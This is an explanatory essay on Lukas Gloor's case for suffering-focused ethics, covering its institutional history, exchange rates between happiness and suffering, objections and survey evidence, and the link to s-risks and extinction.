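# Lukas Gloor's "The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics" and the priority of preventing worst-case AI futures

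## What the essay claims and where it came from

*The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), an essay by Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that preventing suffering deserves special priority in ethics, and that people can accept this while also caring about happiness, love and the fulfilment of their life goals. Gloor uses "suffering-focused ethics" as an umbrella term for any moral view that gives primary or particular importance to preventing suffering.

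Gloor published the essay on 26 August 2016 through the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small research group renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020. The current text, last revised in August 2019, cites work that did not exist when the essay first came out. In the 2016 abstract, Gloor promised "four separate motivating intuitions" in support of the thesis, and in the current version he adds that the four sometimes overlap. CLR now presents the essay as the first of three introductory texts. The second is a paper on suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, and the third is a beginner's guide to reducing them.

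FRI began in July 2013. That month Brian Tomasik, an American software engineer who had been publishing essays on suffering online since 2006, ran a Facebook poll to find a name for an organisation that would study future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. The EA Forum's *Brian Tomasik* entry lists him as a co-founder. Volunteers did all the work in 2013, and the institute spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. It belonged to the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity in the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

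In March 2020 FRI renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Staff had come to see the old name as "confusing and grandiose" for a group of its size (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). They kept "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism on near-term causes. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. Its *About us* page still gives the reduction of involuntary suffering as the group's primary ethical focus, in nearly the same words Gloor used in *Our Mission*, his statement for FRI. The newer page omits his remark that the institute also values happiness, flourishing and people's life goals, but it keeps the commitment to "value pluralism".

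### How much happiness outweighs suffering

The easiest way to distinguish suffering-focused views from similar moral views is by their exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Classical utilitarianism aims for the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, so its exchange rate is one to one. Negative utilitarianism is a family of utilitarian views that prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness, and their exchange rates vary.

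Weak negative utilitarianism gives suffering a finite extra weight, so enough happiness can always outweigh it. Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism adds a lexical threshold, a level of suffering so severe that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. ("Lexical" refers to dictionary order, where no later letter can make up for a difference in the first.) The EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism* entry defines strong negative utilitarianism as the view that no amount of happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering.

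An invented case shows how the four views differ. Happiness and suffering are measured on one scale. In the first scenario, a hundred people each have a headache of 1 unit. In the second, one person undergoes torture of 100 units, so the total suffering is the same. For this example, the weak view gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness, and the threshold view gives them equal weight until one person's suffering passes 50 units. The table shows how much happiness other people would have to gain for each scenario to be good overall under each view.

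| View | To outweigh the hundred headaches | To outweigh the one torture |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | more than 100 units | more than 100 units |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | more than 1,000 units | more than 1,000 units |
| Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism | more than 100 units | no amount |
| Strong negative utilitarianism | no amount | no amount |

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives the threshold view an exact form, stated for whole lives instead of single experiences. Write X ≻ Z for "population X is morally better than population Z", and write [L] for one person whose life as a whole has welfare level L. The view then holds that there is some extremely bad level L such that, for every population X and every population Y made up only of lives worth living,

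X ≻ X + Y + [L].

Adding one life at that level makes things worse, however many excellent lives are added with it. Mogensen treats this as a claim about which outcomes are better, not about what anyone ought to do. He contrasts it with a view he finds suggested in Karl Popper's political philosophy, that people ought to bring about whichever outcome contains the least suffering. R. N. Smart raised the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958, arguing that it would require the painless destruction of all sentient life. A ranking of outcomes does not by itself require anyone to do this, though Mogensen expects many readers to find the ranking objectionable even without such a requirement.

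The three negative views also have a common root, which Tomasik (2013) traces to a conflict between beliefs that many people find attractive:

1. Happiness can outweigh small pains.
2. No pain is infinitely worse than any other pain.
3. No number of days in heaven could make up for a day in hell.

If a day in hell is only finitely worse than a mild pain, and enough happiness can outweigh any number of mild pains, then enough happiness can outweigh the day in hell. This argument of Tomasik's assumes that value adds up in proportion to the number of experiences. Someone who also believes that no amount of happiness can outweigh a day in hell has to give up at least one of these three beliefs. Denying that happiness can outweigh mild pains leads to strong negative utilitarianism, denying that the day in hell is only finitely worse leads to a lexical threshold, and accepting that happiness can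 outweigh the day in hell leads to the weak view.

Tomasik does not know which to give up, and he thinks the choice hardly matters in practice. He guesses that humanity's future holds between one and ten times as much happiness as suffering, and certainly no more than a hundred or a thousand times as much. Under his own version of the weak view, the future would need over a million times as much happiness as suffering to be good on balance, so it is bad under all three variants. That agreement depends on how much weight he gives suffering. Knutsson (2016) calls a view "weak" if it gives suffering any extra weight, however slight. Someone who gives suffering five times as much weight as happiness would call a future with ten parts happiness to one part suffering good on balance, so a view can be suffering-focused without being pessimistic about the future.

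Knutsson also questions whether "equal weight" and "extra weight" can have an exact meaning. For that, happiness and suffering must lie on a single scale with a true zero, an observer must be able to measure them without making value judgements, and the measurements must be comparable between people. He suspects that observers can't avoid value judgements. One observer might say that a researcher's joy at a discovery she has worked towards all her life is as great as the misery of a depressed person about to commit suicide. Another might reply that only a heroin rush, or a degree of happiness no human has ever felt, could match that misery. Both could give happiness and suffering equal weight and still disagree about nearly every real case.

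Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, counts the lack of a common scale as a problem for the weak view in particular. Knutsson replies that a claim of equal weight needs that scale just as much, which seems right. Gloor's essay leaves room for this kind of disagreement, since it allows that some people put suffering first out of temperament, because their rough overall judgements of lives and outcomes tend to be negative.

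People can also hold a suffering-focused view without being utilitarians. Person-affecting views hold that a state of affairs can be bad only if it is bad for someone. They can qualify because a happy person who never comes into existence is not there to miss anything. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, can qualify too, but Gloor says the extra weight must be large enough to put helping the badly off ahead of bringing more people into existence.

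Duty-based views make up another group. In an introduction to the field, Knutsson and Vinding describe moralities centred on a duty to minimise suffering, which also include other duties and rights that protect life and autonomy. They also cite a categorical rule that the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson proposed in 1979: it is unacceptable to benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if this means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Knutsson and Vinding see no sharp boundary to the category, but they ask for a "foremost priority" on reducing suffering, which sounds a little more demanding than Gloor's "primary or particular importance". His looser wording makes the thesis easier to accept, but it also means that two people who accept it may agree on rather little.

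### What kind of argument it is

Gloor argues from four intuitions: making existing people happy matters more than making new happy people, nothing counterbalances torture-level suffering, happiness is the absence of suffering, and other values have diminishing returns. In a note to the essay, he calls intuitions the "indispensable building blocks" of moral views, the fixed points people use to construct a theory and test it. So he describes a situation, invites the reader to judge it, and then asks what principle would explain the judgement.

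Gloor means each of the four arguments to be enough on its own to justify putting suffering first, so a critic who refutes one, or even three, has not refuted the essay. But the arguments support different views. Someone persuaded only by the intuition about torture ends up with a lexical threshold and no particular view about mild suffering such as headaches. A reader who accepts only the intuition about creating new people can still give happiness and suffering equal weight among those who already exist. If a policy would greatly benefit a whole population but leave one member in agony, the first person would reject it and the second might well accept it.

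The essay offers no complete theory to settle such cases. It argues only that whatever theory a person finally adopts should make suffering one of its main concerns. Gloor admits that several of the views behind the intuitions are hard to formalise, and he warns against placing "unreasonable formal demands" on one's values, since human moral intuitions are complicated and may not follow from a few elegant principles. That is a fair defence of an unfinished view, but another of his notes weakens it. Replying to philosophers who doubt that values need to be fully specified, he points out that a person with vague values still has to act, and that those actions then set the missing parameters. By that reasoning, a reader who takes the essay's advice will end up with some exchange rate, and the essay gives little help in choosing it.

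Gloor holds that most suffering-focused views are pluralist, meaning that they recognise other values besides reducing suffering, and he tells readers who share some of the essay's intuitions that they can still care about other things. He also recommends moral uncertainty, which means dividing one's confidence among several plausible theories. A person who finds the four arguments merely plausible would then still have some reason to act on them. How much reason depends on how one weighs rival theories, and Gloor proposes no rule for that. He allows that a person's considered values might include deferring to better-informed future versions of themselves.

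The essay's last commitment, in its closing paragraph, is that activism for suffering-focused ethics should be "strategically smart, non-violent and cooperative", so that people with different moral outlooks can coordinate and avoid zero-sum conflicts. None of the four intuitions implies this. A pluralist can value non-violence for its own sake, but a strong negative utilitarian would have to defend it by arguing that violence and broken trust lead to more suffering in the end.

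The essay makes no argument about artificial intelligence. The closest it comes is a thought experiment about a supercomputer that can produce states of consciousness, which it uses only to consider experiences apart from their place in a person's life. The essay contributes a moral premise to the institute's later work, but that premise implies nothing about AI without further assumptions. According to Knutsson and Vinding, reducing s-risks becomes a key priority if a suffering-focused view is sensitive to the scale of suffering and its holder also believes that s-risks are the largest source of suffering in expectation. Someone with the same ethics but other beliefs about the world could work on factory farming, the suffering of wild animals or the worst-off humans instead.

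FRI's companion papers addressed the empirical questions. Gloor wrote the s-risk paper with David Althaus, and Timelines dates it to September 2016, within weeks of the essay. In his mission statement for the institute, Gloor then made the link to AI explicit, arguing that no other technology could have effects on the future as large and lasting.

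## The four arguments and the objections to each

### Making people happy, not making happy people

Gloor opens his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk with a choice between two planets. On one, 1,000 beings live in misery, and a visitor could give them the means to live happily. The other is empty, and a visitor could bring 1,000,000 happy beings into existence there. Gloor thinks many people would help the 1,000, even though the other trip would produce a thousand times as many happy lives. He then turns the case around. Either 1,000 happy beings become miserable, or they stay happy at the cost of creating 1,000,000 new miserable ones. Most people, he expects, would find it obvious that the first outcome is better. His argument runs as follows:

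1. Relieving the misery of existing beings matters more than creating a far larger number of happy ones.
2. Preventing misery matters equally whether or not the beings in question exist yet.
3. So suffering counts wherever it might occur, while happiness counts mainly for those who exist anyway.
4. So, where a choice affects who will exist, preventing suffering comes before adding happiness.

The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed this idea in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy ..." Christoph Fehige similarly claims that creating a preference and then satisfying it achieves nothing, so only frustrated preferences count. For example, it seems pointless to create vast numbers of beings whose wishes are easy to grant, even though they would be satisfied.

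The choice between the planets may support Gloor's view less than he wants, because the miserable beings already exist and are very badly off. Ord argues that either fact could explain the intuition without any special weight on suffering. He proposes a test in which we can either spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather give the happiness cares at least partly about the worst off, not just about suffering. Gloor can accept part of this objection, since he counts a strong priority for the badly off as suffering-focused. But his reversed case doesn't help him, because a classical utilitarian would also choose 1,000 miserable beings over 1,000,000.

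Gloor concedes in a note that some philosophers, notably Jeff McMahan, defend a symmetrical view, on which the happiness in a life counts in favour of creating it if the misery counts against. Gloor relies on the person-affecting idea that a happy being who is never born misses nothing. But a miserable being who is never born gains nothing either, so the asymmetry needs a further principle. One candidate is that coming into existence can make a person worse off but never better off. According to *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), Jacob Nebel has shown that this principle is more defensible than it looks.

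The same note cites Hilary Greaves on the paradoxes that follow from treating new happy lives as neutral. If adding a happy child leaves a world exactly as good as before, then a world where the child is fairly happy and the same world where the child is very happy are both as good as the world without the child, and therefore as good as each other. Yet the world where the child is very happy is plainly better. A defender can avoid this by saying that the worlds with and without the child are not comparable, but then adding happy people can cancel out a loss to existing people, because the larger world may no longer count as worse despite that loss. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, adds that it is hard to interpret neutrality without creating reasons to prefer an empty future.

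Gloor also relies on what "many people" would say, which experiments can check. Caviola and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the institute's s-risk paper, ran nine experiments on Americans recruited online. (Their abstract gives a total of 5,776 participants, but the recruitment figures for the separate studies add up to 4,776.) In one, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and rated the effect of adding one more person on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person received an average rating of 5.06, and adding an extremely unhappy one 3.08, which are about equally far from 4. Another 369 people's ratings showed the same symmetrical pattern, both for an empty world and for one with ten billion people.

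Anyone who agreed with Narveson would have given the addition of a happy person a 4, so the result is evidence against his slogan as a description of common opinion. It is weaker evidence against the two-planets thought experiment, because participants judged whether a world got better, not what anyone ought to do first. A person can welcome new happy lives and still think it more urgent to help those in misery.

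Other experiments in the series found that people give suffering extra weight. Caviola and colleagues asked participants what percentage of 1,000 people must feel as if they were falling in love, with the rest feeling as if under torture, for the world to be better than nothing. The average answer was about 75%. When the researchers made the happiness and suffering mild and stipulated that they were equally intense, the average fell to about 61%, and the most common answer was 51%.

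Both sides have therefore been able to cite findings from the survey that support them. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), reported the symmetrical judgements about adding people in a chapter on whether creating happy people is good. Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, cites the same paper as a sign that the public favours an asymmetry.

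The clash may come from how the questions were worded. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, found some of the results seemingly contradictory. Reinstein reports that Bruers suggests also asking what share of unhappy people would make the world negative overall. Someone might call a world good if more than 60% of its people are happy, bad if fewer than 40% are, and neither in between. That person weighs happiness and suffering equally, but would look suffering-focused because they would answer "60%" to the question Caviola and colleagues asked. Bruers has only "weak confidence" that people lack the asymmetry about new lives, since he expects their answers to change with the options available. A second, anonymous evaluator objected that an average of conflicting moral positions need not match anyone's view.

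### No happiness counterbalances torture

Gloor next asks the reader to choose between dying painlessly now and going through a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect simulated world and a painless death. The simulation leaves out loved ones and any goals in the real world, so only the quality of the experiences is at stake. If a reader chooses to die now, Gloor takes this to suggest that, for that person, happiness cannot counterbalance torture-level suffering.

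Refusing a week of torture in exchange for forty years of bliss shows only that forty years is too little. Someone who gave torture 3,000 times the weight of bliss would refuse, because forty years is about 2,000 weeks, but would accept a longer reward. To conclude that no amount of bliss could make up for the torture, the reader has to judge that they would refuse however long the bliss lasted.

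Some people accept the bargain, and for them Gloor has a second case, the "consciousness board". A person on a beach walks barefoot over hot sand to swim in the sea and thinks the pain worth it. Now the same person controls a supercomputer that can produce conscious states, and could devote 10% of it to hot-sand moments and 90% to swimming moments. Nothing connects the two: whoever feels the sand never looks forward to the water, and whoever swims has no memory of the sand. It is much less clear that running both is worthwhile. The argument is then:

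1. People accept suffering for later happiness largely because of cravings, goals and a wish for adventure, which belong to a whole life.
2. Those reasons disappear when one subject suffers and another is happy.
3. A subject under torture wants it to stop at any cost, and nothing compensates that subject.
4. So, judged impartially, no happiness elsewhere makes up for torture.

The board example is a good test of whether trades that are acceptable within a life are also acceptable between lives, but it uses a mild pain. If the trade is doubtful because the subjects are not connected, then every trade between separate subjects is doubtful, including a headache for one and joy for another, so only the third step supports singling out torture.

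In a pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and others similarly intense pleasure. All refused to press it, and 13 said that no number of people enjoying the pleasure would change their minds. Yet when Caviola and colleagues asked which worlds were better than nothing, the average participant accepted 28% of people in the worst suffering imaginable if the other 72% had the best bliss imaginable. Few people who believed in a threshold could have accepted that. The button may explain the difference. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues also found that participants required higher ratios of happy to suffering people when they had to push one. This fits Ord's explanation of why readers are troubled by stories in which a utopia depends on the forced suffering of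 innocents. He thinks they object to using the victims, and would do so even if the utopia contained less suffering overall.

Ord's main argument against thresholds uses a series of sufferings from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each is only finitely worse than the one below it, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. With 100 steps, each 20% worse than the last, it would be about 83 million times worse. As in Tomasik's argument about the day in hell, enough happiness would then outweigh the agony, provided the value of happiness can keep growing. Anyone who believes in a threshold has to claim that at least one step is more than finitely worse than the one below it, and Ord finds this implausible at every step.

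Knutsson (2016), in a reply to Ord, denies that the break must be sharp, since some men are bald even though nobody can name the hair whose loss made them so. He adds that a believer in thresholds need not call agony "infinitely worse" than anything, only worse than any number of certain other things. Vinding objects that Ord assumes what he needs to prove, because talk of "finitely many times as bad" already treats value as a real number that adds up. Vinding is right that this assumption needs a defence, but a believer in thresholds who rejects it needs another way to compare one torture with many slightly milder ones, and vagueness about where the threshold lies does not provide one.

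Knutsson also suggests capping the value of happiness. If all possible happiness is worth at most one million units, it can outweigh suffering of 500,000 units but never suffering of two million. This breaks Ord's chain, but it does not single out torture. If pinpricks add up, happiness could not outweigh two million pinpricks of one unit each either.

Ord argues that views that merely give suffering extra weight can make everyone worse off. Suppose each person wants to accept suffering that lowers their wellbeing by 5 units for happiness that raises it by 10. A view that counts suffering more than twice as heavily as happiness would forbid this. Knutsson answers that the extra weight can apply to the person's own good too. If a unit measures how intense an experience feels, a unit of suffering may be worse for someone than a unit of happiness is good for them, in which case the trade may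 benefit no one. He also disputes Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym or sprinting for a bus, since exercise and punctuality prevent later suffering. A cleaner example would be taking money to be made ill in a medical trial and spending it on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine, which it seems sensible to refuse.

The survey also bears on this dispute. In the version with equal intensities, participants accepted that the people described would themselves regard an hour of each experience as neutral overall. On average, participants still wanted those people to be happy about 60% of the time before calling their lives good, which overrides the people's own weighing in the way Ord finds absurd. A large group sided with Ord by answering 50% or 51%.

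### Happiness as the absence of suffering

Tranquilism, which Gloor set out in a paper of 2017, is a view about what makes an experience good. People usually chase pleasures because they would otherwise crave them, and to crave is to want one's present experience to change. Even a supposedly neutral moment tends to include a tight shoe, an itch or some boredom. Intense pleasure drives such things out of awareness, but so does absorption in a game or deep meditation. From this Gloor argues:

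1. An experience is imperfect only insofar as the person having it wants it to be different.
2. A state of contentment contains no such want, so it is already perfect.
3. So replacing contentment with intense pleasure does not improve it, and pleasure matters as a means of ending cravings.

The view has ancient roots in Buddhism and in Epicurus, who wrote that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us.

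Gloor imagines 1,000 Buddhist monks meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all. Nobody can save them, but a button would release a gas that gives them extreme euphoria with no side effects. Pressing it seems nice but hardly urgent. By contrast, turning the mild suffering of 1,000 people into agony would matter enormously. Gloor concludes that raising happiness and raising suffering are not morally symmetrical.

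Someone who values ordinary happiness could give the same two answers. Gloor describes the monks as already having one of the best experiences there are, so moving them to euphoria may be a small change compared with moving someone from mild pain to agony.

Critics also suspect status quo bias, a preference for things as they stand. If the monks were already euphoric, they argue, it would seem bad to send them back to their meditation. Gloor grants in a note that this framing makes the lack of euphoria look worse, but replies that the monks would still be perfectly fine. That is true, but someone who is perfectly fine may still be able to be better off.

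Vinding has the same suspicion about Ord's example, in which a joyful utopia is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its people only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. Ord thinks it crazy to be indifferent to this. Vinding replies that words such as "threat" and "loss" imply disappointment, which the case rules out. He suggests imagining that no world exists yet and choosing between creating blissful people and creating perfectly untroubled ones. He sees nothing clearly wrong with choosing the untroubled world. This is the fairest version of the test, but it is still demanding for tranquilism, because a strict tranquilist must be indifferent between the two worlds, not just find the untroubled one acceptable.

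Many people also value joy for itself and would think a world without love or triumph a poor one, even if everyone in it were calm. Gloor accepts that the reflective part of us cares about such things. He says tranquilism describes the impulsive part, which lives from moment to moment, and he leaves open how to combine the two. That concession narrows the argument considerably, because if people's considered goals count and include joy, then joy has value for them even when they don't crave it.

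### Other values have diminishing returns

Gloor's last case is a version of Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion". A civilisation of ten billion people lives in perfect happiness. Someone could multiply its population by a billion, but everyone's life would then include much mild suffering, some moderate suffering and a few moments of strong suffering, while remaining worth living. Gloor thinks most people would keep the smaller civilisation, at least in some circumstances. Many of them would still welcome doubling the population if every life stayed perfect, so they do value additional happy people. He infers that the value of adding another happy person shrinks as the population grows, whereas another life of misery is just as bad in a huge population as in a small one. On this view, preventing misery takes priority once the population is large enough.

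Caviola and colleagues tested something close to this by asking 789 people to choose between two civilisations that differed only in size, with several Earth-like planets available and no shortage of resources. The scale below runs from 1 (a strong preference for the smaller population) to 7 (a strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

| Lives in both populations | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
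|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

The top and bottom rows fit Gloor's claim well, since participants became less enthusiastic about more happy people and more opposed to more unhappy people as the numbers grew. But the middle row falls almost as steeply as the top one, which suggests that much of the decline comes from a dislike of very large populations as such. Several participants mentioned crowding, although the instructions had ruled it out. The preference for fewer unhappy people was stronger overall than the preference for more happy ones, even after Caviola and colleagues adjusted for the answers about neutral lives.

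Another experiment, with 482 people, is harder to reconcile with Gloor's argument. Participants tended to prefer a world where 1,000 people suffer as badly as possible and another 1,000 suffer almost as badly to a world with only the first 1,000. The second group raised the average welfare. Participants rejected this reasoning when asked about it in general terms, so they may abandon the preference on reflection. But the result shows that people do not reliably think a world gets worse with each additional person who suffers.

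Gloor himself raises the objection that it is hard to build diminishing returns into a theory without making arbitrary choices. A simple formula, invented here for illustration, shows why. Let h be the total happiness in a world and s the total suffering, and let the world's value be

V = 1,000 × h / (h + 1,000) − s.

However large h becomes, happiness never contributes more than 1,000, so any suffering of 1,000 or more makes the world bad. The intuition gives no reason to choose 1,000 over a million. A bigger problem is that adding a very good life can make the world worse. If a world has 99,000 units of happiness and we add one person with 100 units of happiness and one unit of suffering, the happiness adds only about 0.01 to the world's value, while the suffering subtracts 1.

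Gloor wants to avoid that result. In a note, he proposes that minor suffering inside a happy life should not add up in this way, while a separate being who exists only for a few moments of suffering would still make a happy world worse. I think this matches many people's judgement better than the formula does. But it makes how much a pain counts depend on the surrounding life, and the consciousness board was meant to show that happy moments do not compensate the moment that suffers. A reader can hold either position, but holding both requires an explanation of how they fit together.

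### Whether evolution skewed the intuitions

All four arguments depend on judgements that natural selection may have biased. An animal that misses a meal can find another, but one that ignores a predator may die, so selection favours minds that take bad events more seriously than good ones. Caviola and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the worst suffering feels more intense than the best happiness, and perhaps also why some people give suffering more weight than equally intense happiness.

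If pain is more intense than pleasure in animals like us, a classical utilitarian can agree that relieving it usually does the most good, which is roughly how Ord would explain the appeal of negative utilitarianism. The priority of relieving suffering would then depend on how our brains evolved, and would not apply to minds whose pleasures were as intense as their pains. If instead evolution distorted how we weigh pain against pleasure, the intuitions are weaker evidence. The survey suggests that both effects are present. When participants judged mild happiness against mild suffering, 19.6% said that 50% or 51% happy people would be enough. When the instructions stated that the intensities were equal, 37% said so.

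Tomasik replies that ethics need not copy the way an evolved brain adds up its experiences. After a terrible accident, someone who loves extreme sports may wish they had never taken them up, then go back once the memory fades. Deciding later that the fun was worth it does not compensate the person who lay in agony. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues similarly against Ord that people make many trades that look harmful on reflection, such as smoking, so the fact that they commonly accept pain for pleasure does little to justify it. Vinding also asks why anyone should trust the intuition that many small goods can together outweigh a great evil, if intuitions about large numbers are as unreliable as Ord says.

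These replies weaken the case for equal weights but don't restore the case for unequal ones. If an evolutionary explanation discredits both the horror of torture and the readiness to trade pain for pleasure, neither side can rely much on those intuitions. This weakens Gloor's position more than that of a critic who argues from consistency, because his whole case rests on intuitions.

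## From the moral priority to preventing worst-case futures

Gloor's four arguments give a reason to prioritize preventing worst-case futures only when combined with beliefs about how much suffering the future could hold and whether anyone can prevent it. David Althaus and Gloor argued for those beliefs in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016).

### What counts as an s-risk

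S-risks are risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". The paper's current text explains "significant" as relative to the expected future suffering that people's actions can affect. The institute used to define s-risks differently. In *S-risks*, a talk given on the institute's behalf, Daniel (2017) defined them as risks of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far.

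Daniel's definition compares the suffering in an event with past suffering, while the current one compares it with a forecast of future suffering, so an event can meet one definition but not the other. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, imagines a civilisation that never leaves Earth but uses all the energy it can get to run suffering digital minds. Their suffering could easily exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, but it might not count as an s-risk under the current definition if the same thing is likely enough to happen around every star within reach. The current definition is more useful for setting priorities, but two people with different forecasts can disagree about whether the same event is an s-risk.

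S-risks also differ from existential risks, which Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as threats to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. For the reverse case, Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. Humanity would keep nearly all its potential, since there would be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, but the suffering would be immense. The example fits Daniel's definition better than the current one, under which the event counts as an s-risk only if it causes a sizeable share of the suffering we should expect.

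### The added premises

Daniel warns against a tempting shortcut: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. He rejects it because a terrible risk may be too unlikely to matter, or impossible to reduce. The case for working on s-risks therefore needs four more premises:

1. Most of the suffering that people can affect lies in the long-term future.
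2. Futures with astronomical suffering are likely enough to matter.
3. People can make those futures less likely.
4. Few people are trying to, so extra effort goes a long way.

The long-term future matters so much here because it could be so large. For all we know, suffering exists only on Earth, but a civilisation that spread to other stars could contain vastly more minds, perhaps running on computers. Gloor thinks that even a 5% chance that digital minds can suffer would matter a great deal. Space settlement is therefore central to the argument, and Peppiatt's *The Case Against The Stars* uses s-risks to challenge longtermists (people who give priority to the far future) who expect it to do great good.

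On likelihood, Althaus and Gloor argue that many separate routes lead to astronomical suffering and only one has to happen. Gloor lists forces that have already caused large-scale suffering, including Darwinian competition, hatred of outgroups, war and indifference to farmed animals. Daniel stresses that most of them don't require anyone to want suffering for its own sake, and he considers s-risks not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. As an invented example, if twenty independent routes each had a 1% chance, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one occurs. But the routes are probably not independent. If all twenty required space settlement, and settlement had a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one occurs couldn't exceed 5%.

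Althaus and Gloor admit that a process indifferent to suffering might also create happy minds by accident. They reply that anyone who gives suffering at least some priority will probably find that the bad accidents outweigh the good ones. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes a premise that looked purely factual depend on an ethical view. They add that far fewer arrangements of matter would contain something we value highly than would contain strong suffering.

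They also argue that avoiding terrible futures may be easier than achieving excellent ones, since creating vast happiness without vast suffering is like hitting a bull's-eye. But closing one route to disaster helps less when there are many others. In the example with twenty independent routes, eliminating one would lower the total risk only from 18.2% to 17.4%. Broader measures could affect many routes at once. Daniel suggests strengthening international cooperation, though he says researchers don't yet understand the strategic picture very well.

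The claim that s-risks are neglected was easier to defend in 2016, when Althaus and Gloor could call their institute the only organisation with s-risks as its main focus. The Center for Reducing Suffering, where Peppiatt wrote his book as a research intern, now works on them too. Althaus and Gloor expect the topic to stay unpopular because thinking about vast suffering is depressing and preventing it doesn't appeal to people's wish for themselves and their families to survive.

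### Why scale matters so much

Gloor calls a moral view "downside-focused" if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad futures less likely, and "upside-focused" if it mainly recommends making very good futures more likely. To show what a downside-focused view implies, he asks the reader to imagine that 10% of possible futures continue just like today and another 10% contain astronomical suffering.

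Gloor gives no amounts of suffering, so suppose that a future like today's contains 1 unit and an astronomically bad one contains 1,000,000. One project would turn every future like today's into a paradise without suffering. Another would cut the chance of astronomical suffering from 10% to 9%, with a future like today's taking its place. The expected reductions in suffering are:

- Creating paradise: 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 units
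- Preventing astronomical suffering: 0.01 × (1,000,000 − 1) ≈ 10,000 units

The second project would be better even with a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, because its expected benefit would be about 1 unit. With a chance of 1 in 10 million, it would be worse. Nobody can estimate the effects of present-day research on the far future precisely enough to tell those two cases apart, so the argument from scale is inconclusive without the premise about tractability.

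Upside-focused people can make the same kind of calculation about an astronomically large paradise. Gloor thinks something close to such a paradise is about 40 times less likely than the many outcomes in which space settlement brings much less happiness. He also estimates that a view that gives extra weight to suffering is downside-focused only if it treats preventing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times more important than creating the best possible happiness. His 2016 essay sets a much lower bar for a suffering-focused view, so someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight as happiness would meet it but may not prioritise s-risks. Views that place little value on creating happy beings lead to prioritising s-risks more easily, because they give less reason to pursue a vast paradise.

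### Preventing extinction

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. On their test, buying more tickets is good only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate. If H is expected happiness, S is expected suffering and r is the exchange rate, the future has positive expected value when

H − rS > 0, or H / S > r.

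Suppose two people agree about every fact and expect 50 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. The one with an exchange rate of 10 gets 50 − 10 = 40 and should want humanity to survive. The one with an exchange rate of 100 gets 50 − 100 = −50 and, on this test alone, should not want it to. Someone who believes in a lexical threshold would reject the future at any ratio if it were certain to contain suffering beyond that threshold.

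Althaus and Gloor think the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering is above one and plausibly quite a bit higher, but they dismiss the figure of 1,000,000 to 1 that some prominent effective altruists had given them privately. They say most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain enormous amounts of it. People with moderate exchange rates between suffering and happiness will therefore find it hard to know whether their own rate is above or below the ratio.

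In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus argues that we may be too ignorant to make the common assumption that the long-term future is good on average. Optimists usually argue that our descendants will have better technology and more time to reflect, and will mostly use them to get what people value. But even if our descendants succeed, they may accept much suffering as a side effect, as people do now when they eat meat.

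Another argument for human survival, which even a strongly suffering-focused person could accept, is that whoever settles space in our place might be worse. Suppose that after human extinction, another species has a probability p of colonising space and would cause x times as much suffering as humans would have. Extinction then increases expected suffering only if px > 1. If p is 20%, the other species would have to cause more than five times as much suffering. It would probably also start millions of years later and reach fewer galaxies. Humans have extended moral concern to strangers and some animals, but they also invented factory farming, so it is hard to be confident that another species would be five times worse.

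Humans might also relieve suffering that would otherwise continue, such as that of wild animals, but they might instead spread wildlife to other planets. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million Earth-like planets with wild animals would, in expectation, add as much wild-animal suffering as there is on Earth.

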